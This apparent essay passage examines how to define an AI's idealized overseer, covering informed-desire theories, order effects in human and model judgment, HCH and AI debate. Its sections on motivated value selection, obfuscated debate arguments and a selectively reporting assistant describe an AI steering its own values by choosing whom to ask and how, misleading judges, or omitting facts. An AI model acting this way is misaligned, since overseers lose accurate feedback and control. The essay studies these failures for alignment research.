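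Railton saw that making a person fully informed could disturb what he was trying to measure, as an instrument can interfere with its own reading. He said that attributing interests to people would require a "perturbation theory", an account of how far the procedure itself had altered the person, but he didn't supply one. He did offer some reasons for optimism. One was that people who come to share beliefs tend to become more alike in their desires, so fixing all of someone's beliefs might fix most of their desires too.

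### Vivid facts

Brandt and Railton both require the person's knowledge to be vivid, and David Velleman criticized this part of Brandt's definition in 1988. People respond to facts as they represent them, in words, pictures, statistics or memories, and the same fact can move someone in one form but not in another. If no form is the correct one, no response counts as the person's response to the fact itself.

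In the clinic example, whether the overseer approves can depend on how they learn the facts. If they learn all four, including S, from a report, the final tally is +0.5. If they also watch a film of a birth that goes wrong in an ambulance, and the film doubles the weight of Q, the tally is −1. If a second film, about a baby whom the city hospital saved, then doubles P to +12, the tally runs −2, +4, +1, +3, and the overseer approves by a wide margin. The films tell the overseer nothing false and nothing that was not in the report.

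A designer could try several presentations and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the AI learns that the verdict depends on who makes the films, though not which presentation is right. Sobel points out that ice-cream tasters do something similar when they cleanse their palates between flavours and vary the order. They can do this because there is an ordinary way of eating ice cream that the test can match. The nearest equivalent for the clinic might be to show outcomes in proportion to how often they happen. If two women in a hundred arrive too late, showing one film about each outcome gives the rare event half the screen time.

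Allan Gibbard raised a different problem in 1990. He imagined a diner who would be too disgusted to eat in company if vividly aware of what goes on inside people's bodies as they eat. These facts are true and concern the dinner, but few people would conclude that the diner is wrong to want to eat with friends. A defender of Brandt could insist that the wish is irrational, but it is hard to see what mistake the vivid information would correct.

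### Lives that do not fit in one mind

Sobel's defence of informed desires is a little surprising, because fifteen years earlier he had called the full-information approach unworkable. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues from the premises that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another as it would have been. By this argument, an overseer who had her first child in the village, with a midwife she has known since childhood, cannot compare that birth with a first birth among strangers in the city, because she can no longer experience one.

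Sobel considers two ways of arranging this. In the first, the overseer has the experiences in series, but the earlier ones affect the later ones, so a second "first" birth isn't really a first. In the second, the overseer lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. Sobel thinks this amnesia model is more plausible but finds two faults with it. The person who remembers everything has an outlook quite unlike the one from which they lived each life, so they may misjudge what those lives were like. Recovering the memories of so many lives at once might also drive them insane. A designer can stipulate that the overseer stays sane, but perhaps no one who resembles the real overseer would stay sane.

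He also objected that an idealized person's outlook changes over time, so there are many fully informed versions of the overseer, and they may give conflicting advice. He added that an idealized person, having known a much better state, might regard their ordinary self roughly as people regard life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the ordinary self would be better off dead.

*Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, points out that the argument assumes the idealized judge must never make a mistake. Without that premise the argument loses most of its force, since an overseer with a patchy memory of many lives can still compare them roughly, as people routinely do. The outline adds that demanding perfection would defeat any moral theory, because someone could always make the right answer depend on whether a certain computer program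 ever halts, which no general method can determine. It also dismisses the worries about insanity and contempt as "obvious anthropomorphisms", which is odd if the idealized judge is a human overseer, though it may be fair if an AI does the judging.

Sobel's argument rules out an overseer who can rank every possible life exactly, but not one who can rank most of the pairs that come up. One reader of the outline wondered how Sobel could be right, since some comparisons are easy. If Alice spends her one day of life reading a good book and Bob spends his being beaten up by baboons, anyone can tell whose life is better. Another reader answered that anyone can also tell that some programs halt, and this doesn't refute the proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

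Others deny that the experience is necessary. Anton Tupa, in a doctoral thesis that the outline summarizes, thinks that a judge could assess a life from a sufficiently complete description. Whether or not that is true in general, the clinic's overseer can ask women who have given birth in both places. crazy88 and the co-author suggest that many versions of the overseer each live one life and then vote and trade with one another, so nobody needs amnesia. However, no member of this parliament can compare their own life with all the others. The two writers accept this limitation because Yudkowsky's proposal only has to help an AI *find out* what people value, with reasonable accuracy, whereas a theory that defines value must be right in every case.

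### Does the informed self still speak for the overseer?

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that even if a person could be fully informed, the wishes of her informed self might not matter to her actual self. Norlin (1995) describes one of Rosati's cases in a review of her paper. A tactless person freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how that feels to them, her informed self needs empathy, which she lacks. When the empathetic self tells her to stop, she may not care, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate wants it.

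Rosati also doubted that such an adviser is possible. She argued that choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, means choosing which sensibilities to have. Anyone able to appreciate both lives would be too changeable to have a settled personality from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati's argument shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine.

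Carlsmith gives an extreme case of this worry with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that ordinary Joe lacks the concepts to understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and draws an analogy to abstract jazz. Asked whether it is conscious, he thinks the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake, and by hypothesis Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. Carlsmith still can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has become an alien who shares his name. He notes that people don't consult a galaxy-brained version of a dog when deciding whether to put the dog down.

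According to Shemmer, Rosati herself allows that an informed self can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person seek a wider view. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers her by counting a person's ideals among their motivations. This answer applies to the tactless friend only if she wishes she were kinder, because the empathetic self then represents that wish.

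Shemmer proposes a condition that suits AI oversight rather well. The informed self may only give advice that the actual self could, at least in principle, reasonably accept. The actual self need not follow the justification personally, but someone they have good reason to trust must be able to. For example, an informed self who has converted to a religion on evidence that allowed the conversion but did not require it may not urge the original self to convert. Under the same condition, an AI could not close the clinic on the advice of an idealized overseer whose reasoning nobody the actual overseer has good reason to trust could follow. Galaxy Joe would have to find someone Carlsmith already trusts who can understand his light machines. A drawback is that, without such a person, the condition would block galaxy Joe's advice even if he were right.

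*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) describes David, a miserable traveller who is about to switch on a dull radio station, unaware of a music festival nearby. Would David's informed self want him to go? If only the informed self could know, the account rests on an unexplained desire and threatens to become circular. If observers infer the answer from David's present tastes, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid, and someone who has never heard music has no such tastes. If they infer the answer from the music lover he would become, the present David has no reason to care, because he feels nothing for music.

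That last step seems too quick. Someone who has never tasted pineapple feels nothing for it either, and it would be strange to tell them they have no reason to try it. But they can enjoy pineapple without first being changed. Zhuang's point gets stronger the more the informed self's preference depends on a change in the person, and Carlsmith's galaxy-sized brain is an extreme case. Which changes an overseer could accept and still be the same judge is partly a question about psychology.

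### Only the facts that correct a mistake

Many of these problems come from requiring "full" information. A more modest definition gives the overseer only the facts that would correct a mistake about means, so Lonnie learns that he is dehydrated and a thirsty person learns that the glass contains bleach. Gibbard's diner learns nothing about digestion, because the diner was not mistaken about how to have a pleasant dinner. In the clinic case, S is included because the overseer wants safe births and has a wrong idea of the journey, and the films are left out, so the tally is +0.5.

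An AI could in principle do this, as a reader explained in a comment on crazy88's essay. It would model how the person decides, separate what they ultimately want from what they believe, replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. This requires neither a galaxy-sized brain nor amnesia. Railton's account also permits a shortcut. He held that the facts about dehydration make clear liquids good for Lonnie, and that Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts. An AI that knows Lonnie wants to feel better can therefore check whether he is dehydrated, without modeling Lonnie-Plus.

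The weak point is separating wants from beliefs. Carlsmith argues that humans have no separate place where their goals are stored, only a mix of feelings, habits and opinions. Suppose we leave S aside, and the AI discovers that nobody in the village remembers the promise, R. The verdict then depends on why the overseer cared about the promise, which the overseer may never have considered. If the overseer cared about it only to keep the villagers' trust, R drops out. P is then added to a tally of zero and counts in full, Q takes off 1.5, and the overseer approves at +4.5. If keeping promises matters to the overseer for its own sake, R stays and the overseer rejects at −0.5.

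The modest rule also excludes some information that people are glad to have. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Denny knows that $10,000 would save several lives through a malaria charity, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano with it. If he vividly imagined saving those lives, he would donate the money. Denny has made no mistake about means, so under the rule he would still buy the piano. If the AI should instead predict what he would choose after vividly imagining those lives, the rule has to allow vivid imagination, and Velleman's objection applies again.

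Norlin suggests a middle course, in which a person has "full" information when they know everything they are capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept this, since she speaks of ordinary good conditions, in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The philosopher Don Loeb, whose 1995 paper largely sides with Sobel, objected that learning everything would take lifetimes, and that restricting people to the science of their own day makes their good depend implausibly on when they live. The second objection is serious for a theory of what is good for people. It is less serious for an AI, which has to act on the science of its day whatever its definition says, just as neither Arthur nor Hugh could have taken penicillin into account in 1900.

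### Judging one action instead of a whole future

Christiano has Hugh rate actions, which reduces how much Hugh needs to know. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he describes an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can guide the AI by working out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the AI knows, without knowing where the diamond is.

Suppose Arthur has scanned the boxes and is 90% sure that the diamond is in box B, while Hugh, who hasn't seen the scan, would guess A. If the definition uses what Hugh knows today, Arthur predicts that Hugh would approve of A, so he takes A and expects to miss the diamond nine times out of ten. If the imagined Hugh has seen the scan, he approves of B, and Arthur takes B. If the imagined Hugh has opened both boxes, Arthur is 90% sure that he would approve of B, and takes B again. Once Hugh has all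 of Arthur's evidence, giving him more doesn't change what Arthur does.

But this relies on the stakes being equal, as they are with two boxes and one diamond. It fails for the bridge, which Arthur drove across believing that Hugh knew whether it would hold. If Hugh has only Arthur's knowledge and still rates the best action 1 and the rest 0, he weighs a 1% chance of death against a longer drive and rates the detour 1, so Arthur takes it. Defining Hugh as knowing more than Arthur therefore made the AI more reckless. If the ratings instead reflect how bad a collapse would be, Arthur takes the detour under either definition of Hugh.

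Matching Hugh's knowledge to Arthur's also weakens several of the philosophers' objections. Hugh can rate a choice between two boxes without living two lives, forgetting one of them, or acquiring galaxy Joe's concepts. Christiano expects that even a limited idealization could be enough for preferences about an AI's behaviour, though it would be far too crude for preferences about whole worlds. Velleman's objection still applies, because Hugh has to receive the scan in some form. Rosati's objection also still applies when an action will change the people it affects. For example, an AI that offers someone a drug to make them more sympathetic is proposing only one action, but the offer raises Rosati's question about the sympathetic life and the obtuse one.

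The overseer may also find it hard to learn everything the AI knows. Christiano wants to train AI systems on verdicts that people have actually reached, which limits the reflection to something like a week of work with existing AI systems. He left open whether that is enough to understand what an AI understands about a decision. A week would be enough to learn about the ambulance base, which can be explained in a sentence. But an AI that has learned from thousands of obstetric records may predict that closing the clinic is dangerous without having any single fact it could show the overseer.

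If the AI has not read the health authority's plans, a well-matched overseer doesn't know about S either and rejects the closure, rating it −0.5. But this overseer knows that nobody has checked, and can rate a phone call to the health authority above both closing the clinic and refusing to close it. An overseer who already knows every fact, and who gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, would never approve of the call, so an AI that follows them would never make it.

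## Which arguments the overseer hears, and in what order

Two overseers can know the same facts about the clinic and still reach opposite verdicts. An overseer may know that the village has a written promise but not think of it while deciding unless somebody mentions it. So after deciding what the overseer knows, a designer still has to decide which considerations the overseer hears, how they are worded, and in what order.

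Suppose the clinic's overseer hears the three arguments in the order P, Q, R instead of the standard R, P, Q:

| Argument heard | Weight | What it adds | Tally afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +6 | +6 (in full, since the tally is at zero) | +6 |
| Q | −3 | −1.5 (half, since the tally is positive) | +4.5 |
| R | −2 | −1 (half, since the tally is positive) | +3.5 |

The overseer now approves the closure at +3.5, whereas the standard order led to rejection at −0.5. P comes before there is any tally to oppose it, and the overseer then gives both objections half their weight. An overseer who counted every argument in full would finish at +1 in any order, so the difference comes entirely from the habit of discounting unwelcome arguments. Leaving an argument out can have the same effect as moving it. If nobody mentions Q, the tally in the standard order ends at +1 and the overseer approves.

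### Order effects in people

The order in which moral cases are presented can affect even the judgments of professional philosophers, whose job is to weigh arguments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed pairs of cases, in varying order, to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody acts. In Switch, a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, the bystander shoves one person into its path. When philosophers saw Push first, 73% rated the two acts the same, compared with 54% when they saw Switch first. For people outside universities, the figures were 68% and 53%. People who had just condemned the push tended to judge the switch more harshly, while opinions of the push changed much less.

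Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a fairer test of reflection in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, against 49 for the rest, but the order effect was no smaller. Overall, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% when it came second. The effect was also no smaller among specialists in ethics or among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems.

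Wording made a bigger difference. Participants chose between a programme certain to save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all or none. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when equivalent options were worded in terms of lives saved.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to an overseer. Someone who rates Switch after Push has seen one more case than someone who rates it first. Push may draw attention to the person on the side track, and a change of mind for that reason looks more like learning than bias. The clinic's overseer gives a verdict only after hearing everything, so the closer comparison is a question that people answer after seeing both cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked one such question, about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving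 others is worse than killing them as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had seen Switch first and 46% if they had seen Push first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared. Also, 98 seconds is much shorter than Christiano's few hours.

Later experiments have at least confirmed the effect on single cases. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, repeated the trolley comparison with 162 people and again found that seeing Push first made Switch seem less acceptable, while seeing Switch first didn't change judgments of Push. When they replaced the people on the tracks with teacups, order still affected whether participants thought someone should break one cup to save five, so the effect doesn't depend on strong emotion.

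In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) tested whether the order in which people consider legal cases affects their decisions, in five studies with 1,023 people, mostly laypeople. In one study, participants ruled on whether a patient with multiple sclerosis could lawfully end his life in hospital so that he could donate his organs. Of those who saw this case first, 61 out of 98 allowed it, compared with 39 out of 101 of those who had just considered an otherwise identical request from a patient with depression.

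A second study in the series found the opposite effect. Its participants judged shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate. In one version the sailors drew lots and the loser consented. In the other, two senior men simply killed the apprentice. Participants rated the reasonableness of the senior men's defence at 51.5 out of 100 when they saw that version first, and at 36.2 when they saw it after the fairer one. A designer therefore can't just subtract a known bias from the verdict, because an earlier case may make the next one seem either more similar to it or more different.

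Troop and Lagnado also review older research on the order of evidence within a single trial, which is closer to the clinic's situation. Most of those studies found that later evidence weighed more, though some found that earlier evidence did. The overseer's habit of halving favours whatever comes early, so it is only one of the patterns that real people show, and perhaps not the usual one.

A newer experiment did find an advantage for going first. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates between two AI systems about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Each side had three turns, and readers gave their verdict only after the final turn. They named the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories,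 and each story always had the same speaking order. Readers got one story right 72% of the time and another 29%, so some of the gap may reflect which stories were easier.

### Order effects in language models

If an AI predicts its overseer's verdict, or a designer lets a language model stand in for the overseer, the model's own sensitivity to order matters too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions. On 21 of them, GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred whichever answer came first. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. The bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The clinic example is a close case, since half a point decides it.

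Order affects moral judgments too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models assign blame differently depending on whether they give the verdict or the explanation first, although small changes in wording matter little. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that it remains unsettled whether order affects models more than people.

When models argue with one another, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that the first agent to speak had more influence on the group's final answer, while *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that the second speaker had the advantage when debaters took turns. A longer exchange may reduce the effect of speaking order. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for three AI debaters on abortion, climate change and gun violence.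 The first speaker pulled the others' attitudes towards its own side early on, but this effect had mostly disappeared by the concluding remarks. This gives mild hope that a long enough reflection will cancel out the effect of its starting point, though the study measured attitudes reported by models, not verdicts reached by people.

### The egoist novel

Order and wording would matter less if a designer could keep out arguments that work by trickery. Carlsmith shows why this is hard with an imaginary novel that contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An overseer who thinks of herself as an altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too. It is unclear whether her reflection should include reading it.

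The overseer may well call a novel brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. Asking her doesn't settle which it is, because her answer depends on whether she has read it. Full information doesn't settle it either, because the disagreement need not be about any fact.

Carlsmith considers a test on which it counts against a piece of persuasion if it would have worked whatever its content. He imagines Bob, a fiery orator who could convince his audience of anything, and a pattern of pixels with the same power. Someone Bob has convinced of a view has little reason to trust it, since Bob could as easily have convinced them of the opposite.

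The experiment with the detective stories came close to applying this test. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches using padding, jargon, logical fallacies or constant references back to its opening facts. Sometimes that side was accusing the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it. The test should catch padding that helps true and false accusations alike.

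Carlsmith himself sees two difficulties with the test. First, some ordinary ways of acquiring values would fail it. For example, people become attached to their home town, but would have become attached to a different one had they grown up there. Second, the usual objection to Bob is that his speeches don't track the truth, and that objection fails if there is no independent truth about values, as on the view Carlsmith is examining.

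The test also lets through anything that misleads *because of* its content. Suppose someone tells the clinic's overseer that in ten years no woman from the village has died on the way to give birth in the city. This is true because the women have been giving birth in the village. The claim passes because it reassures the overseer about the journey that Q concerns, which a claim about bus timetables would not have done. The egoist novel also passes, since a cookbook of the same length would not have converted its readers.

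The two cases need different remedies. Someone can answer the claim about the journeys simply by pointing out that hardly anyone has made one. No missing fact would answer the novel, so a designer has to decide whether an altruist who becomes an egoist by reading it has learned something or lost something.

### An AI that chooses its questions

Whoever chooses the arguments may have a stake in the verdict. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an AI that learns its values by asking people questions, but already has some values that make certain answers more convenient than others. If it understands the people well, it can ask whoever is likely to give the answer it wants, and choose a time when they are tired or especially alert. It can phrase the question ambiguously or ask a leading one. If its programmers expect it to generalize from simple examples,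 it can ask about Switch or about Push, depending on which principle it would like to learn. It can do all this without lying. At the extreme, it might bribe or threaten the person, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

Armstrong shows why an AI might do this without any hostility to its programmers. Imagine an AI that is split 50–50 on whether the right thing is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death scores one point on the view that favours it. It can also ask its programmers which view is correct, and it already knows that they will say "cake". If it asks, it will care only about cake, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays at 50–50 and causes three deaths, for an expected score of

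0.5 × 3 = 1.5

So the AI doesn't ask. If it could have made three cakes or caused one death, it would have made an effort to get the answer.

His remedy is a condition on how the AI learns. Whatever facts are taken as given, the AI's actions must not change the probability it expects, on average, to end up assigning to each view of what is right. An AI that already expects to hear "cake" must then treat cake as correct now, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet. In the clinic case, an AI could not improve its chances of closure by presenting P first.

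Whether Arthur can influence the rating he follows depends on how the designer defines Hugh's reflection. The designer could use the rating Hugh would give after hearing the arguments in an order fixed beforehand, so that nothing Arthur shows the real Hugh changes the target. If the designer instead uses the rating Hugh would give after seeing whatever Arthur decides to show him, Arthur can pick an order that leads Hugh to approve. The first definition is clearly safer, but someone has to choose the order.

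### Rules for choosing and ordering the arguments

The most inclusive rule is to let the overseer hear every argument until some limit on pages or hours runs out. This favours whoever writes the most and whoever decides what counts as one argument, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose someone divides P into three arguments worth +2 each: fewer mothers die in the city hospital, fewer babies die, and fewer women suffer lasting injuries. In the standard order, R takes the tally to −2. The first two pieces count half and bring it to zero. The third counts in full and takes it to +2, and Q brings it down to +0.5. The overseer approves the closure, although dividing P added no new information. The rule also favours whoever orders the arguments, because they choose which ones fall beyond the limit.

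Courts and debating societies give each side equal time instead. Some evidence supports hearing two sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific topics before and after they read an exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when two AI debaters argued for opposing answers, and didn't improve when a single AI expert argued for one answer. Both debaters wrote each round at the same time, and the experimenters showed the debates in both orders to balance out any advantage from position.

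If each side gets equal time, whoever defines the sides controls which arguments are heard and for how long. In the clinic example, P would get as much time as Q and R together, so an objection about safety and an objection about a promise would have to share a slot. Someone who wants to keep the clinic open only for low-risk births might not get a slot. Equal time also doesn't determine who goes first, and the speakers in the detective debates had equal turns.

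If the designer draws the order at random, nobody controls it, and the verdict on a close question is partly luck. If a fair coin chose between P, Q, R and R, P, Q, the clinic would close half the time. That may be acceptable for an angry email, but the village could reasonably object. An AI that can ask for a second draw could also abuse the rule by asking again until it gets approval. Researchers who use models as judges often show them several orders and combine the results. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that even the order of the criteria on a scoring sheet biases model judges, and it recommends averaging over balanced orders. Averaging +3.5 and −0.5 gives +1.5, so the clinic closes. If closure instead required approval in both orders, the clinic would stay open, so the outcome now depends on who chooses how to combine the results.

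Letting the overseer choose the order seems the most respectful rule, but they need to know roughly what the arguments are to choose sensibly, and even a list of titles introduces the arguments in an order and wording that someone else supplied. The rule also lets the overseer's first inclination strongly affect the outcome. If they grew up in the village, they will probably ask about the promise first, and the example then ends in rejection whichever of the other two arguments comes next. They may not notice that the order influenced them. In the study of the shipwrecked sailors, 61% of participants said that the first case had not influenced their judgment of the second. Some were surely right, but philosophers with supposedly stable opinions were just as easy to sway as the rest.

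The last rule excludes arguments that some person or AI judges manipulative, which gives that judge something close to a veto. If the judge dismisses R as sentimental, the overseer hears only P and Q, in that order, and approves at +4.5. Letting the overseer decide what to exclude would avoid the veto, but people are bad at spotting manipulation. Liu and colleagues found that only 30% of the readers of a doctored debate could identify the doctored side. Readers reported bias almost as often in untouched debates (49%) as in doctored ones (55%). Those who did identify the doctored side were less likely to believe it (48% against 63%), but they were no better at naming the culprit, presumably because they also discounted that side when it was right.

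An AI might be a better detector, but it would have to be trustworthy, because AI systems can themselves be persuasive. Alternatively, the designer could keep every argument and have someone restate each one briefly in plain words. This would remove most of the padding and jargon, and if the originals stay available, a mistaken restatement is easier to spot than a missing argument. Restating would work well for the ambulance base and the promise. A one-page summary of the egoist novel would probably convert nobody, which is a good result only if the novel was brainwashing.

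## AI assistants that take part in the reflection

An overseer with a long case file will probably want an AI's help, because restating every argument in plain words is a lot of work for a person and very little for an AI. Help becomes hard to refuse when the overseer cannot assess a proposal at all. Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up everything a capable AI could do that they don't understand. An assistant gives them another option, because it can explain the design, look for faults in it, or break the question into pieces that a person can judge.

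In the reflection procedure, the assistant advises the overseer and has no vote. But an overseer who gets the facts, objections and explanations from an assistant may well end up with the assistant's verdict, in which case an AI that follows the overseer is really following another AI.

### Finding facts and finding faults

The simplest assistant is a fact-finder, which looks things up. In the clinic example, it reads the health authority's plans and reports the ambulance base, S, which moves the tally from −0.5 to +0.5. Suppose the plans also include the loss of some maternity beds at the city hospital, with a weight of −2. If the assistant reports both facts, S adds 1, the beds subtract 1, and the overseer still rejects the closure at −0.5. If it reports only S, the overseer approves. Everything the assistant reported is true, and an overseer who hasn't read the plans can't notice the omission.

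A critic waits until the overseer has a draft verdict and then argues against it. This seems promising because recognizing a good objection is usually easier than thinking of one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that gives some evidence on this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. People judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, discussed each claim for three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and judged it again. The experimenters told the AI which side to argue, and half the time it was the wrong one. In 223 sessions the AI happened to argue against the person's first answer, so it acted as a critic. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 75% of the time (about 62 sessions), while people whose first answer was right abandoned it 51% of the time (about 71 sessions). Overall accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to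 58.7%.

That critic objected whether or not it had good grounds. One that objected only after finding a real fault would presumably do better, though the overseer would then also have to trust that its silence meant there was no real fault.

### Copies of the overseer

One response to the worry that a stranger's judgment will replace the overseer's is to use copies of the overseer as assistants. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh types in a question, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The procedure is called HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

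One reader asked how such a process gets anything done, since an infinite tower of Hughs does no work if each Hugh passes his question on unchanged. Another reader replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split the rest into smaller ones. For example, a mathematician might see that he could prove a theorem if he had three lemmas, ask a different copy of himself for each lemma, and assemble the proof from their replies.

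The clinic question can be split in the same way. Suppose each copy has an hour and may ask up to three questions, and the copies in the bottom row may not ask any:

- Should the clinic close?
  - How much safer are births in the city hospital?
    - How many births does the village have in a year?
    - How often do births go wrong in each place?
  - How many women would not arrive in time?
    - How long does the drive take?
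    - How much warning do women in labour usually have?
  - What was the village promised?

One copy replies that the village has fifty births a year, another that the drive takes forty minutes, and the copies above them combine such figures into answers for Hugh. He reads three short replies and gives his verdict. Hugh and his seven copies have spent eight hours in total, but none has thought for more than an hour, so each stays as close to the ordinary Hugh as Christiano wanted.

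Splitting the question loses information, though. The copy who looks up the drive doesn't know why the time matters, and forty minutes may be right for a summer afternoon but badly wrong for a January night. Nobody in the tree asks whether the ambulance service is about to change, so Hugh never learns of S. He also still has to read the three replies in some order. If he reads the replies about the promise, safety and the journey in that order, he rejects the closure at −0.5 as before.

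A bigger tree can do more, but nobody knows how much. A reader asked Christiano what the hardest problem is that a tree could solve if it had ten levels and each person had a day and asked ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion people, who think for three million years in total. Christiano guessed that it could perhaps get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, depending on the person, and added that most people aren't so optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. This is a fair objection, because everyone in the tree starts with what Hugh knows and has one day to learn the rest.

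Limits on the number of levels also help to pin down what HCH means. Without them, the definition can have several solutions. In one that the same reader suggested, every copy gives a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. This is consistent, since each copy gives the answer only because it read it from the copy below. Christiano agreed that if the questions can go round forever, specifying Hugh doesn't fix a unique HCH, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. With ten levels, the copies at the bottom have nobody to ask, so the questions can't go round forever. The designer can also limit the number of consultations. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organization Ought, describes a scheme in which the whole tree shares a fixed number of calls, and HCH is the case where that number is unlimited.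 Under a fixed limit, a copy who uses all the calls on birth statistics leaves none for questions about the roads.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected generally that Christiano's plans for training AI systems along these lines had many free variables, and that he could not see any one consistent setting under which the whole scheme works. The small tree has a similar problem. If each copy of Hugh has an hour, he stays sane and predictable but has to split questions finely, and each split loses some context. A month per copy preserves the context but allows the changes in outlook that the short limit was meant to prevent.

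### Two debaters and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different use of assistants in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which has won. The three researchers hoped that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty would be the best strategy for a debater trained to win.

The judge doesn't need to understand the whole question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that has written a large change to a computer program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes one step, where the function calls a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), arguing that the library behaves differently. The AI cites the documentation,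 and the opponent replies that the documentation describes another version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If an argument rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. The debaters follow a single path down, and the judge checks only the claim at the end of it. The debater making the argument still has to get the other 999,999 right, because the opponent could have chosen any path.

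Everything then depends on the opponent's choices, and in the clinic example also on who goes first. One debater argues for closure and has P. The other argues against it and has Q and R. They take turns:

| Who speaks first | Order of arguments | Tally after each | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debater for closure | P, Q, R | +6, +4.5, +3.5 | Approve |
| The debater against closure | Q, P, R | −3, 0, −2 | Reject |

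Whoever speaks first wins, although both debaters are honest and neither leaves anything out. If the debater for closure also has the ambulance base, whichever side speaks first can still win, but the debater against closure now has to open with Q to do so. If that debater opens with R, the tally runs −2, +1, −0.5, +0.5 and the clinic closes.

People don't reason by keeping a tally, and earlier experiments disagree about which speaker has the advantage. A designer can have both debaters write at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did, though the overseer must still read one of them first. If the overseer somehow weighed P and Q together, starting from a tally of zero, both would count in full. The tally would be +3, R would bring it down to +2, and the clinic would close, so a rule that favours neither speaker would still decide the case.

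### Arguments too tangled to judge

A dishonest debater can mislead the judge with a long argument. Suppose the advocate of closure gives a hundred-step calculation concluding that no woman will arrive too late. The opponent is certain that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake, because each step, taken alone, looks 99% likely to be right. The judge examines whichever step the opponent picks, finds nothing wrong, and decides for closure. Yet if the steps are independent, the chance that all hundred are right is only about 37% (0.99^100). Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared unexpectedly in debate experiments.

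An earlier remedy required debaters to write out their entire case in a form a person could check. This works in theory, but it loses the main advantage of debate, that most of the case never has to be written out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what each debater has to do. In their protocol, which they call prover-estimator debate, the roles are unequal:

1. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims.
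2. The estimator gives each of them a probability.
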